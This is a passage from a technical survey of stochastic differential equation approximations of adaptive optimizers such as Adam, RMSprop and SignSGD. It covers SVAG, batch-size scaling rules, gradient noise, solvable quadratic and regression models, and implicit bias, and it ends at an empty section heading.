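The weights add up to one, so the mean of ĝ is still the true gradient. Their squares add up to ℓ², so the standard deviation of the noise grows by a factor of ℓ. For ℓ = 2, the weights are about −0.82 and 1.82. With a batch of 256, ℓ = 8 gives as much noise as a batch of 4, and ℓ = 32 would give as much as a batch of a quarter of an example.

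SVAG changes the other settings to follow the η² limit. It divides η by ℓ, divides 1 − β1 and 1 − β2 by ℓ², and multiplies ε by ℓ. Each step then covers 1/ℓ² of the time of an original step, so ℓ² steps replace one. At ℓ = 8, this takes 64 steps and 128 batch gradients. At ℓ = 1, the weights on the two gradients are 0 and 1, so SVAG is the original algorithm. The distance between SVAG and the equation is at most a constant times η²/ℓ². The proof does not need the earlier condition on skewness, because combining the two gradients reduces skewness roughly in proportion to 1/ℓ.

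Malladi and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 using Adam with a batch size of 256, and ran SVAG up to ℓ = 8. The curves for total noise variance, gradient length, training accuracy, and test accuracy all stayed close to those of ordinary Adam. The theorem does not cover the two accuracies, which jump whenever a prediction changes. The curves also stayed close for RMSprop on CIFAR-10, and for Adam on two language models, RoBERTa and a small GPT.

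This agreement bears on whether an equation can leave the squared slope out of v. In a coordinate with mean gradient ḡ and noise σ, SVAG's average movement per original step is

ηḡ / √(σ² + ḡ²/ℓ²)

If ḡ equals σ, this rises from 0.71η at ℓ = 1 to 0.99η at ℓ = 8. If ḡ is ten times σ, it rises from about η to 6.2η. Strong signals in many important coordinates should therefore have made the curves diverge. Some runs also used β1 = 0.9, where the equation's constant for m is 100,000, so that constant caused less error than the bound allows. The evidence is still indirect, since four summary numbers can agree even when individual coordinates differ.

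### Small networks and a saddle

Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues simulated their equations directly with Euler–Maruyama. To keep the computation manageable, they chose small networks, computed full gradients and added artificial Gaussian noise with the same variance in every coordinate. They tested a fully connected network on breast cancer data, a convolutional network and a small transformer on handwritten digits, and a small residual network on CIFAR-10. For all four networks, their equations matched the loss of RMSprop and Adam more closely than those of Malladi and colleagues did.

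Only the newer Adam equation includes (∇L)² in v and the current gradient's share of m. Both terms matter most early in training, when gradients are large. On a convex quadratic the two equations eventually agree, but a loss with two minima can make an early error permanent. Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues used

L = ½(−x² + 2y²) + ¼(x⁴ + y⁴) − (x³ + y³)/30

This loss has a saddle at the origin and minima at x ≈ 1.05 and x ≈ −0.95, where its value is about −0.29 and −0.22, respectively. With η = 0.001, β1 = 0.9, β2 = 0.999 and noise of 0.1, Adam and the newer equation reached the same minimum, while the older equation reached the other.

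These simulations are a weaker test of continuous time than they appear. They used Δt = η, and with that choice the Euler–Maruyama step for RMSprop is

θ ← θ − ηP⁻¹(∇L + σz)

where z is a standard Gaussian vector. This is RMSprop itself with artificial noise. The only remaining difference is that the simulated v receives the expected squared gradient, (∇L)² + σ², instead of the actual one. The comparison therefore mainly tests the formula for v and, for Adam, the treatment of the current gradient. On those points it is convincing, but the noise was weak: σ was 0.01 in three of the Adam network tests and 0.00001 in the residual network. Those conditions favour an equation that keeps (∇L)². The SVAG runs used real batch noise, and there the term seems to have mattered little.

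### Two rules for changing the batch size

The equation of Malladi and colleagues can also be tested without simulating it. Two runs with the same values of σ₀ = ση, ε₀ = εη, c₁ = (1 − β1)/η² and c₂ = (1 − β2)/η² have the same equation, so their parameters should have nearly the same distribution at equal times kη².

Let δ be the factor by which the batch grows. (Malladi and colleagues call it κ, while Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues call it δ and use κ for the learning-rate factor.) The noise σ falls by a factor of √δ, so η must rise by the same factor to keep σ₀ fixed. Then 1 − β1 and 1 − β2 must rise by a factor of δ, and ε must fall by a factor of √δ. The number of steps falls by a factor of δ, so both runs process the same number of examples. These changes make up the square-root scaling rule, which the table compares with a rival rule for a batch four times larger.

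| Setting | Original | Malladi and colleagues | Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| η | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| β1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| β2 | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.998 |
| ε | 10⁻⁸ | 5 × 10⁻⁹ | no rule |
| Weight decay | 0.1 | no rule | 0.2 |

With the usual β1 of 0.9, the square-root rule breaks down for large increases in batch size. It sets the new β1 to 1 − 0.1δ, which is zero at δ = 10 and negative beyond that. Going from a batch of 256 to 8,192 would require β1 = −2.2, and m would then grow without limit. This problem did not arise in the experiments of Malladi and colleagues because they started with β1 much closer to 1, using 0.999 for images, 0.99375 for RoBERTa and 0.9875 for GPT. Even at the largest ImageNet batch, 128 times the original, β1 was 0.872. Raising β to the power δ is a safer version of the same idea because the result is never negative. In the example,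 it gives a β1 of 0.656 instead of 0.6 and almost exactly the same β2.

Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues object that the rule preserves the equation but not its starting point, since u = v/σ² grows by a factor of δ if the initial v stays the same. This does not affect standard Adam, which starts v at zero. For other starting values, dividing the initial v by δ keeps the initial u unchanged.

Their own rule is instead meant to keep training leveling off at the same loss. Near a minimum, they bound the remaining excess loss by a quantity proportional to η/√B, so when B rises by a factor of δ, η can again rise by a factor of √δ. The bound does not involve β1 or β2, so they set these by requiring m and v to keep pace with θ, and conclude that 1 − β should also rise by a factor of √δ.

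This last step in the argument is doubtful. In the noise-dominated conditions that they assume, a coordinate with curvature h moves a fraction ηh/σ of the way to its minimum at each training step. The larger batch multiplies η by √δ and divides σ by √δ, so this fraction grows by a factor of δ. Keeping pace with that change would then give the rule of Malladi and colleagues again. A factor of √δ suits signal-dominated coordinates, where the step has size η regardless of the noise.

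### Results at larger batches

Malladi and colleagues tested the square-root rule on image and language models. Perplexity, the usual score for language models, is the exponential of the average loss per token, and lower is better.

| Model and data | Largest batch | Result across batch sizes |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 and ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 8,192 (from 256) | Test accuracy within 3 points |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 32,768 (from 256) | Validation accuracy down by at most 1.5 points from about 74% |
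| RoBERTa-large, Wikipedia and books | 8,192 (from 1,024) | Validation log perplexity of 2.1 ± 0.1 |
| 12-layer GPT, WikiText-103 | 8,192 (from 1,024) | Validation log perplexity of 5 ± 0.1 |

The ImageNet row is for ε = 10⁻⁸. With a negligible ε, the gap reached 3 points by a batch size of 16,384. The language results agree less closely than they appear to, because a difference of 0.1 in log perplexity is a difference of about 10% in perplexity. After further training on standard language tasks, though, the RoBERTa models had similar scores, ranging from 0.873 to 0.877 on detecting duplicate questions, for example.

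CIFAR-10 distinguished poorly between the scaling rules. A linear rule, which multiplies η, 1 − β1 and 1 − β2 by δ, reached about the same final accuracy, but it followed the small-batch training curve less closely and caught up only after the scheduled drop in η. On ImageNet, the linear rule lost a lot of accuracy. Malladi and colleagues also tried scaling only some of the settings on CIFAR-10. Scaling all four worked best, and leaving β2 unscaled came second. All of these runs used warm-up and learning-rate schedules, which the theorems do not cover.

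Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues compared the two rules by training a language model with 160 million parameters using AdamW. They trained it at nine pairs of β1 and β2, with 256 sequences per batch for 4,800 steps, and then used each rule to scale each pair to a batch of 1,024. Their rule gave the lower perplexity for all nine pairs. Starting from β1 = 0.9 and β2 = 0.95, their rule reached a perplexity of 20.4, while Malladi and colleagues' rule reached 145.8, or 24.2 when weight decay was also doubled.

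Several of the scaled settings coincide, so the runs with doubled weight decay form a single grid of test perplexities:

| | β2 = 0.975 | β2 = 0.95 | β2 = 0.9 | β2 = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β1 = 0.95 | 19.58 | 19.35 | 19.24 | not run |
| β1 = 0.9 | 20.64 | 20.22 | 19.72 | 19.58 |
| β1 = 0.8 | 23.37 | 21.36 | 20.45 | 20.31 |
| β1 = 0.6 | not run | 185.4 | 42.7 | 24.2 |

Perplexity is lower with a higher β1 in every column and with a lower β2 in every row. The newer rule's advantage therefore comes entirely from reducing β1 less. The larger reduction of β2 that Malladi and colleagues prescribe did better at every β1, but a separate test without momentum or weight decay slightly favoured the smaller reduction, so the evidence on β2 is mixed.

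The comparison also kept the number of steps fixed, although the square-root rule requires a quarter as many, so the large-batch runs saw 10 billion tokens instead of 2.5 billion. *Complete-muE* (2026) explains that, with the number of steps fixed, raising η by √δ preserves σ₀ but makes the equation's total time, kη², δ times longer, while leaving η unchanged preserves the total time but lowers σ₀. The 160-million-parameter test therefore shows which settings work well with four times the data, but not which rule reproduces the original run. Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues add that it may be better not to reduce β1, and perhaps to keep the same η.

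### Language models in 2025 and 2026

Later experiments support parts of the square-root rule, sometimes different parts. In the most favourable test, Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues (2025), in *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration*, trained transformers at several batch sizes and searched for the best η at each. The best value at one batch size carried over to the others when they applied the square-root rule, but drifted when they didn't. They extended the rule to AdamW by adding weight decay to the linear-loss calculation, and found that weight decay must also rise by √δ, as in the rival rule. When they kept the number of steps fixed and let the larger batches see more data, the best η hardly moved, as preserving kη² would require. This result conflicts with the momentum-free test of Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues, where the best η doubled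 under similar conditions.

Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025), in *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, found less support for the square-root rule for η. They tuned Adam for a model with 30 million parameters at batch sizes from 1 to 4,096. The rule predicts that η will rise 32-fold between batch sizes of 1 and 1,024, but the best value rose only about threefold. The default β1 = 0.9 worked well throughout, contrary to both rules. However, the loss at a batch size of 1 was almost flat across the whole range of η they tried, so the position of the optimum there means little, and the threefold rise may understate how much η can safely change.

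Marek and colleagues' result for β2 fits the square-root rule well. They recommend keeping the memory of v fixed in tokens instead of steps, by replacing β2 with β2 to the power δ. When the batch size drops from 512 to 1, β2 rises from 0.95 to 0.9999. The square-root rule gives almost the same number, since its equation also keeps the memory fixed in examples. They then repeated an earlier experiment in which batches of 16 and 32 had done worse than batches of 128 and 256. With β2 adjusted, the small batches did as well as the large ones. *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (2024) had already found that β2 between 0.99 and 0.9995 helps small batches considerably, while 0.95 suits large batches and short runs.

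*Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (2026) combines these findings in its batch-size experiments. It multiplies η and weight decay by √δ, raises β2 to the power δ and leaves everything else unchanged, including β1. No single equation justifies this mixture. *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026) suggests that no fixed recipe will be best everywhere. It tested 216 combinations of fixed, square-root and linear scaling on language models, keeping the amount of data constant. The best combination changed with the target batch size and differed between language and images.

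The linear-loss formula helps explain why the exponent for η varies. A larger batch lowers only σ, so once the signal dominates, a further increase hardly changes the mean step, and the square-root argument no longer applies. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) treats the square root as a local approximation that flattens out at large batches. It also describes how, if the batch size jumps during training, v still reflects the old noise for a while, so Adam behaves like SGD with a fixed preconditioner and the best exponent rises from one half towards one. With β2 = 0.95 this lasts only about twenty steps.

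*How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) reviews a formula for Adam in which the best learning rate η falls once the batch size exceeds the gradient noise scale, roughly the batch size at which noise and signal are equally large. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) points out that the derivation of this scale assumes SGD, so it is uncertain whether the scale applies to Adam.

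### Does noise dominate, and does it have heavy tails?

Malladi and colleagues measured noise only as a total over all parameters, which can hide strong signals in individual coordinates. Suppose that a million coordinates each have a noise variance of 1, and that ten of them have a mean gradient of 10 while the rest have a mean gradient of zero. The total noise variance is then 1,000 times the total squared signal, but in each of those ten coordinates the squared signal is 100 times the noise variance. A test of the equation's condition would have to measure the ratio of noise to signal in each coordinate.

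The square-root rule nevertheless preserved accuracy at batch sizes where noise did not dominate for much of training. Either the rule works beyond the conditions of its proof, or final accuracy is not sensitive enough to show the error. The second explanation is plausible for CIFAR-10, because the linear rule also worked there.

Researchers also disagree about how the noise is distributed. Brownian motion is a suitable model if the noise has finite variance and is the sum of many small contributions. Heavy-tailed noise produces extreme values much more often than Gaussian noise does, and in some models its variance is infinite. It is modeled in continuous time by a Lévy process, whose sudden jumps can carry the parameters out of a minimum much sooner than Brownian motion would. Malladi and colleagues cite experiments by Simsekli and colleagues in 2019 and Zhang and colleagues in 2020 that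 reported heavy tails. Based on such findings, Zhou and colleagues built a Lévy equation for Adam in 2020, but they did not prove that it approximates the algorithm.

The criticism is that Simsekli and colleagues measured the tails with an estimator meant for single numbers. According to Malladi and colleagues, later work showed that this estimator can classify a multidimensional Gaussian as heavy-tailed when applied to vectors. Pooling coordinates with different variances can cause such an error. If half the coordinates have a standard deviation of 1 and half have 10, each is Gaussian, but the pooled values have a kurtosis of 5.9 instead of the Gaussian 3. Kurtosis is the average fourth power divided by the squared variance, and it rises with the frequency of extreme values.

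This criticism removes one piece of evidence for heavy tails but doesn't show that the noise is Gaussian. With a finite training set, the noise at any fixed parameter setting has finite variance, but its higher moments may be large enough to make a Brownian model inaccurate. Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues cite experiments suggesting that much of the heavy-tailed noise in language models comes from rare words. SVAG replaces each step with many smaller ones whose combined noise is closer to Gaussian, so its results suggest that heavy tails mattered little for test accuracy in the networks tested.

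Adaptive steps may also make the shape of the noise distribution less important. Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues analysed sign descent with noise from a Student's t distribution with two degrees of freedom, which has infinite variance. Close to a minimum, the drift was only about 11% weaker than with Gaussian noise, whereas SGD would diverge. They take this as support for Adam's success under heavy-tailed noise. However, the argument applies poorly to Adam with β2 = 0.999, because an extreme gradient raises v and shortens the steps in that coordinate for about a thousand steps or more, rather than affecting only one step as in sign descent.

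## Solvable models: which directions are sped up and which are damped

On a quadratic loss L = ½ Σᵢ λᵢθᵢ² with a diagonal noise covariance Σ, each coordinate moves independently, so the equations for SGD and RMSprop have exact solutions. These solutions give how fast each coordinate approaches the minimum and how widely noise scatters it there.

### Decay rates and residual loss

In a coordinate with curvature λ and noise variance σ², SGD follows

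dθ = −λθ dt + √η σ dW

where k steps take a time t = kη. The noise averages to zero, so the mean of θ decays like e^(−λt). The average of θ², written V, loses 2λV per unit of time through the drift and gains ησ² through the noise. It stops changing when the two are equal, at V = ησ²/(2λ).

RMSprop divides both terms by P. In a noise-dominated coordinate with β2 close to 1 and a negligible ε, P is nearly constant at σ, so

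dθ = −(λ/σ)θ dt + √η dW

The decay rate is now λ/σ and the stationary variance is ησ/(2λ). The loss remaining in a coordinate is half its curvature times its variance, which is ησ²/4 for SGD and ησ/4 for RMSprop. The curvature cancels because θ varies less in a steeper direction, but the same displacement adds more loss. Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues find the same stationary variance for Adam, so momentum does not change it.

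These formulas assume that the gradient stays small compared with the noise. The typical gradient at stationarity is √(ησλ/2), which is well below σ when ηλ/2 is well below σ. With λ = 100, σ = 10 and η = 0.001, the typical gradient is 0.7, compared with a noise of 10. The continuous-time approximation introduces little error at these settings. The true stationary variance of SGD is about 5% higher than the formula gives.

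Suppose that H and Σ are both diag(100, 1), so that σ is 10 in the steep direction and 1 in the shallow one.

| | SGD, steep | SGD, shallow | RMSprop, steep | RMSprop, shallow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decay rate | 100 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Stationary variance | 0.5η | 0.5η | 0.05η | 0.5η |
| Residual loss | 25η | 0.25η | 2.5η | 0.25η |

At equal learning rate η, RMSprop behaves exactly like SGD in the shallow direction and damps the steep one. Since η can be tuned separately for each algorithm, it is fairer to compare them at the same total residual loss. RMSprop can then use a learning rate 9.2 times larger than SGD's, so the shallow direction converges 9.2 times faster than under SGD and the steep direction about 8% slower.

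### The noise and the axes both have to cooperate

In this model, RMSprop divides by σ without measuring λ, which evens out the decay rates only because σ happens to be the square root of λ. If the noise were equally strong in both directions, P would be a multiple of the identity and RMSprop would be SGD with a different learning rate. If the noise were stronger in the direction of lower curvature, with Σ = diag(1, 100), the decay rates would be 100 and 0.1, and their ratio would rise from 100 to 1,000.

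Linear regression is the standard case in which gradient noise follows curvature. The gradient from one example is the prediction error times the input vector, and the Hessian H is the average of the input vector times its transpose. When most of the error is random noise in the labels, the noise covariance Σ is therefore proportional to H. *When and How SignSGD Outperforms SGD* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds its theory on this alignment and cites theoretical and empirical work that also finds it in deep networks.

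The choice of axes matters as much as the noise. Rotating the example by 45 degrees turns both H and Σ into matrices with 50.5 on the diagonal and 49.5 off it. Each coordinate now has the same noise variance, so P is 7.1 times the identity. The decay rates become 14.1 and 0.141, returning their ratio to 100. RMSprop is now equivalent to SGD with a learning rate of η/7.1 and has lost its advantage.

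Wang and colleagues tested both conditions on a regression problem with many curvatures, using SignSGD, which applies sign descent to batch gradients. They kept the amount of data and the total noise fixed and tuned each learning rate separately. SignSGD ended with a much lower loss than SGD when the noise followed the curvature and the axes matched. Making the noise equal in all directions, or rotating the features, reduced this advantage. When they set the noise covariance to a power γ of H, SignSGD reached a lower loss than SGD only for γ close to 1, so approximate alignment in a real network may not be enough to produce the advantage.

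### SignSGD in three phases

Far from a minimum the gradient exceeds the noise, and the formula λ/σ no longer applies. For SignSGD with Gaussian noise, a single formula covers the whole range. If a coordinate's mean gradient is g, its average speed is

erf(|g| / (√2 σ))

The error function erf rises from 0 to 1 and measures how much more often the batch gradient has the right sign than the wrong one. Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues divide the motion into three phases.

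| Phase | Gradient relative to noise | Average speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | above 2.1 | 0.97 to 1, nearly the sign flow |
| 2 | 1.4 to 2.1 | 0.84 to 0.97 |
| 3 | below 1.4 | about 0.80 times the gradient over σ |

The boundaries between phases are rough. At the upper end of phase 3, the linear formula gives a speed of 1.13, but no coordinate can move faster than 1 on average. Coordinates also pass through the phases at different times. In the example, both coordinates start at distance 1. The steep coordinate starts with a gradient ten times its noise and stays in phase 1 until its distance falls to 0.21, while the shallow coordinate starts in phase 3.

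RMSprop with a long memory makes a similar transition. When gradient and noise are equal, the linear-loss formula gives it a speed of 0.71, compared with 0.68 for SignSGD. When noise dominates, RMSprop is 25% faster than SignSGD.

In phase 3, doubling σ halves SignSGD's decay rate and doubles its residual loss. For SGD, it quadruples the residual loss without changing the decay rate. Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues confirmed both patterns in simulations on a quadratic and concluded that adaptive methods are more resilient to noise. But this comparison holds the learning rate η fixed. If all coordinates have the same σ, SGD with its learning rate divided by σ behaves exactly like noise-dominated RMSprop. The linear dependence on σ is then an automatic adjustment of the learning rate, which is convenient, but the geometry changes only when σ differs between coordinates.

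The formula also explains why SignSGD tolerates the infinite-variance noise mentioned earlier. For a small gradient, the average speed is the gradient times twice the probability density of the noise at zero, so extreme values don't affect it. For the same reason, SignSGD is a poor substitute for RMSprop when the noise rarely comes near zero. For example, if the noise is always +1 or −1 with equal probability and the mean gradient is 0.5, the noise alone decides the sign, and SignSGD makes no progress on average. RMSprop would have v ≈ 1.25 and would move downhill at 0.45η per step.

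Weight decay adds a limit to how far noise can spread the parameters. AdamW shrinks each parameter by a fraction ηw per step without dividing by P, so the decay rate in a noise-dominated coordinate becomes λ/σ + w. The stationary variance is

ησ / (2(λ + wσ))

which never exceeds η/(2w), however large σ becomes. Adding the penalty ½wθ² to the loss instead does not have this effect. The penalty's gradient then goes through the division by σ as well, the decay rate is (λ + w)/σ, and the variance keeps growing in proportion to σ.

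Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues describe decoupled weight decay as crucial for stability at high noise. Their calculation places the minimum at θ = 0, so shrinking the parameters does no harm. With a minimum at θ*, the same equation gives a mean position of λθ*/(λ + wσ). For λ = 1, w = 0.1 and σ = 10, the mean is halfway between zero and the minimum, and it approaches zero as the noise grows further. The loss stays bounded, but in the extreme case this is because weight decay holds the parameter near zero regardless of the data.

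### Exact results for regression with many parameters

Real inputs are correlated, and the noise in a regression gradient depends on the current error. *Exact Risk Curves of signSGD in High-Dimensions* (Xiao, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) solves SignSGD for this case. The inputs are Gaussian with covariance K, which is also the Hessian. Each step uses one new example, and the learning rate is η/d for d parameters. As d grows, fluctuations in many coordinates average out, so the loss on new data in each individual run approaches a deterministic curve. A weak approximation does not guarantee this for individual runs. The curve was accurate at d = 500, and it also described regression on CIFAR-10 images and film reviews well, although those inputs are not Gaussian.

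Xiao and colleagues compare their equation with the one for SGD and separate four effects. SignSGD behaves as if its learning rate were divided by the typical gradient length, so it slows down far from the minimum and speeds up close to it. The shape of the label noise multiplies the drift by a factor ψ, which is 1 for Gaussian noise and larger for heavy-tailed noise. The drift in coordinate i is divided by √Kᵢᵢ, as in the RMSprop model. Finally, taking signs changes the correlations in the noise. In the rotated example, it lowers the correlation between the two coordinates from 0.98 to 0.87, which makes the noise variance in the shallow direction 6.4 times larger than under plain division by P.

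The third effect determines how fast SignSGD converges. The convergence speed depends on the ratio of the average eigenvalue to the smallest one, computed from K for SGD and from K with each row divided by √Kᵢᵢ for SignSGD. For K = diag(100, 1), this ratio is 50.5 for SGD and 5.5 for SignSGD, which gives the factor of 9.2 found above. After a random rotation in high dimension, all diagonal entries of K are nearly equal, so the benefit disappears.

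Taking signs also discards the gradient's magnitude, which can slow convergence. When K is the identity and the label noise is Gaussian, rescaling has no benefit, and SignSGD with one example per step and its best learning rate converges at only 41% of the rate of well-tuned SGD. It converges faster than SGD in this setting only if ψ exceeds about 1.57. Xiao and colleagues expect Adam to have the same diagonal preconditioner in this limit, but they support this with a heuristic calculation rather than a proof.

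Two papers from 2026 extend the analysis to curvatures that fall off as a power law. Kim, Song and Yun (2026), in *Scaling Laws of SignSGD in Linear Regression*, leave out label noise. SGD's gradient noise then shrinks as the fit improves, but SignSGD's steps stay the same size, so at a constant learning rate its loss levels off at a floor. Before that, it learns faster than SGD, because dividing by the square root of the loss speeds up progress as the loss shrinks. If SGD's loss falls like k^(−x) after k steps, the corresponding part of SignSGD's loss falls like k^(−2x/(2−x)), so k^(−1) becomes k^(−2). Kim and colleagues find that SignSGD uses computation more efficiently where noise limits SGD, and that lowering the learning rate at the end of training can improve it further.

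Wang and colleagues study the opposite case, where label noise dominates. When the noise is aligned and the axes match, every decay rate λ becomes √λ up to a constant. This helps most when the target depends heavily on shallow directions. In one such problem, ten times as much data cuts SGD's best achievable excess loss by a factor of 2.0 and SignSGD's by 3.5. In an easier problem, both gain equally from more data, but SignSGD can use larger batches without losing accuracy. Ten times as much data raises the largest useful batch size about 1.6-fold for SGD and fourfold for SignSGD. Experiments showed the same order, with Adam between the two.

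SignSGD learns faster but removes noise more slowly. The table for H = Σ = diag(100, 1) suggests why. The shallow direction accounts for 1% of SGD's residual loss but 9% of RMSprop's, and noise in that direction takes longest to decay after the learning rate drops.

Wang and colleagues also fitted their formula to language models with about 100 million parameters. They used runs at batch sizes of 64 and 128, and the fitted formula predicted the loss curve at 256 well for both SignSGD and Adam. This supports the way batch size enters the formula, but it is a weak test of whether λ becomes √λ, because the exponents were among the seven fitted constants.

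### Why the parameters do not follow a Gibbs distribution

In statistical physics, a system with energy L at temperature T has a Gibbs distribution, in which the probability density of θ is proportional to e^(−L(θ)/T). Points with lower loss have higher density, and a wide minimum has more total probability than a narrow one of equal depth. If SGD's noise has the same variance σ² in every direction and at every point, its continuous-time equation has exactly this stationary distribution, with T = ησ²/2. RMSprop and Adam generally change the stationary distribution as well as the speed at which training approaches it.

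Even with a constant P, RMSprop's noise is generally the wrong size to produce the Gibbs distribution. An equation with drift −P⁻¹∇L has that distribution if its noise covariance per unit of time is 2TP⁻¹. RMSprop's is ηP⁻¹ΣP⁻¹, so Σ would have to equal 2TP/η. When noise dominates, P is the square root of Σ, so this holds only if σ is the same in every coordinate. On a quadratic loss, the Gibbs distribution gives every direction an average loss of T/2, while RMSprop left 2.5η in one direction and 0.25η in the other because each coordinate has its own temperature, ησᵢ/2.

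A preconditioner that varies with position adds another distortion. *A Stochastic–Geometric Theory of Scaling Laws in Grokking* (2026) derives an approximate equation for Adam in which a preconditioner of this kind multiplies both the drift and the noise. Take one parameter, and suppose that the noise has the right size, 2T/P(θ), everywhere. The stationary density is then proportional to

P(θ) e^(−L(θ)/T)

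The parameter moves slowly where P is large, so it spends more time there. Algorithms designed to sample from the Gibbs distribution cancel the extra factor by adding T times the derivative of 1/P to the drift. RMSprop and Adam have no such term. With several parameters, the entry of P for one coordinate can depend on another coordinate. P⁻¹∇L is then generally not the gradient of any function, and probability can circulate even when the distribution has stopped changing.

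Memory complicates this further because the next move depends on m and v as well as θ. A stationary distribution must therefore cover all three jointly, and the distribution of θ alone mixes the behaviour at many values of v. Close to an isolated minimum, the noise level hardly varies, so v is nearly constant and these last two effects fade, but the unequal temperatures remain.

### Regression with many exact solutions

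With more parameters than training examples, linear regression has many solutions with zero loss, and the preconditioner P affects which one training reaches. If P is fixed, every step has the form P⁻¹Xᵀc, where the rows of X are the training inputs and c is some vector of errors, so the total displacement does too. The difference u between the solution reached and any other exact solution satisfies Xu = 0. Then uᵀP(P⁻¹Xᵀc) = 0, so u is perpendicular to the displacement in the inner product defined by P. By Pythagoras, training ends at the exact solution nearest the start, where the squared length of a displacement d is Σᵢ Pᵢdᵢ². Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018) point out in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* that the step size does not affect this end point as long as training converges.

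The smallest example is one equation, 2a + b = 5, with training starting from a = b = 0. The gradient is always a multiple of (2, 1), so gradient descent moves along the line through zero in that direction and reaches (2, 1), the solution nearest to zero in ordinary distance. Steps that use only the sign of the gradient raise a and b equally and reach (5/3, 5/3). RMSprop and Adam also end there if v starts at zero, ε is negligible and training converges, because √v for a stays twice as large as √v for b.

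If P changes during training, the end point depends on when it changes. If P has equal entries until the error has halved, and entries in the ratio 2 to 1 after that, training ends at (1.83, 1.33), midway between the two solutions. Changing P earlier or later gives any other point between them.

The stabiliser ε produces such a change on its own. In *Dual Space Preconditioning for Gradient Descent in the Overparameterized Regime*, Ghane, Akhtiamov and Hassibi (2026) study Adam without either running average, so that each coordinate moves by −ηg/(|g| + ε). This is sign descent while gradients are much larger than ε, and gradient descent with learning rate η/ε once they are much smaller. For 2a + b = 5 with squared loss and very small steps, training ends at (1.690, 1.621) with ε = 0.1 and at (1.775, 1.450) with ε = 1. Raising η to 0.2 with ε = 1 moves the end point to (1.766, 1.468). Ghane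 and colleagues prove for a related update that every step size within some range gives a different end point. But the update can only settle at a solution if η is of the order of ε or smaller, so with the default ε of 10⁻⁸ it would continue to behave like sign descent.

The point (5/3, 5/3) is also the solution whose largest coordinate is smallest, but sign-like methods do not reach that kind of solution in general. Gunasekar and colleagues give an example of steepest descent in a different norm, ℓ₄⸝₃, where the end point depends on the step size and is not the nearest solution in that norm even for infinitely small steps. Ghane and colleagues tried their Adam-like update on 100 equations with 200 unknowns. With a small ε, the end point was about equally far from the solution nearest in ordinary distance and the one nearest by largest coordinate.

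If a changing preconditioner P is the second derivative of a fixed convex function of θ, training with very small steps again ends at the nearest solution, in a distance defined by that function. RMSprop's P is not the second derivative of such a function, because it depends on past gradients. For AdaGrad, an older method that divides by the root of the summed squared gradients, Gunasekar and colleagues do not expect a rule for where training ends that holds for every step size.

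Rescaling every coordinate by the same number causes none of these problems. Singh proves that in continuous time, training then follows the same path as gradient descent at a different speed. The dependence on the path therefore comes from giving coordinates different factors, not from adaptivity alone.

### When a fixed preconditioner improves test error

The equation 2a + b = 5 also shows how the choice of solution affects error on new data. Suppose that inputs have two independent features with mean zero and variances 4 and 1, so the training input (2, 1) is one standard deviation from the mean in both. Errors of Δa and Δb in the parameters then add 4Δa² + Δb² to the average squared test error. The table gives the contribution to this error from label noise with variance 1, and the error without label noise for two kinds of true parameters. In the first, a and b both have variance 1.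 In the second, a has variance ¼ and b has variance 1, so the target relies more on the feature that varies less.

| Entries of P | Solution | From label noise | Equal true parameters | Target on the weak feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 (gradient descent) | (2, 1) | 0.68 | 1.60 | 1.36 |
| 2, 1 (square root) | (1.67, 1.67) | 0.56 | 1.78 | 1.11 |
| 4, 1 (natural gradient) | (1.25, 2.5) | 0.50 | 2.50 | 1.00 |

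The best method depends on the target and the label noise. With equal true parameters, gradient descent has the lowest total error until the label noise variance reaches about 1.4, the square-root method is best from there up to 13, and natural gradient descent is best above 13. If the target relies on the weak feature, natural gradient descent is best at every noise level.

Amari, Ba and colleagues (2020), in *When Does Preconditioning Help or Hurt Generalization?*, prove the general version for large regression problems with more parameters than examples. Among fixed preconditioners, the natural gradient minimises the error due to label noise. With twice as many parameters as examples, that minimum equals the variance of the label noise. The preconditioner P that minimises the remaining error is the inverse covariance of the true parameters, which nobody knows in advance. A target that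 the model cannot represent acts much like extra label noise, and the natural gradient is also better in that case.

They note that Adam's square root lies between gradient descent and the natural gradient. In the noise-aligned model above, RMSprop's P has the same proportions as the middle row of the table, so the square root may be a reasonable compromise when the noise level is unknown. The benefit depends on knowing the population covariance of the inputs, not only their covariance in the training set. Using the full covariance matrix of the training inputs leads back to gradient descent's solution, because each step is still a linear combination of those inputs. Steps with a diagonal P are not restricted to such combinations.

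Amari and colleagues found the same trends when they trained small two-layer networks to imitate other networks on image data. As they added label noise, the test error of gradient descent rose faster than that of the natural gradient. These experiments are only indirect evidence about Adam, because they included neither Adam nor RMSprop and the theory excludes most preconditioners that change during training.

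Singh tested Adam and eight other optimisers, each at its best learning rate, on recovering a 40 × 40 matrix of rank 3 from too few measurements to determine it. The matrix was written as a product of two factors. Gradient descent from a small initialisation then favours low-rank answers, which suits this target. The four optimisers that do not depend on the choice of axes all recovered the matrix better than the five that do, which include Adam and RMSprop. Adam's relative error stayed between 0.56 and 0.58 over a hundredfold range of learning rates. Gradually replacing its separate values of v with one shared number reduced the error from 0.57 to 0.20.

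Dependence on the axes is only part of the explanation. SignSGD with momentum recovered the matrix almost perfectly when Singh lowered its learning rate slowly enough. Another preconditioner did worse than Adam, with an error of 0.61. It does not depend on the axes, but it makes small and large singular values grow at similar speeds.

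## Full-batch training: oscillation and the curvature the preconditioner adapts to

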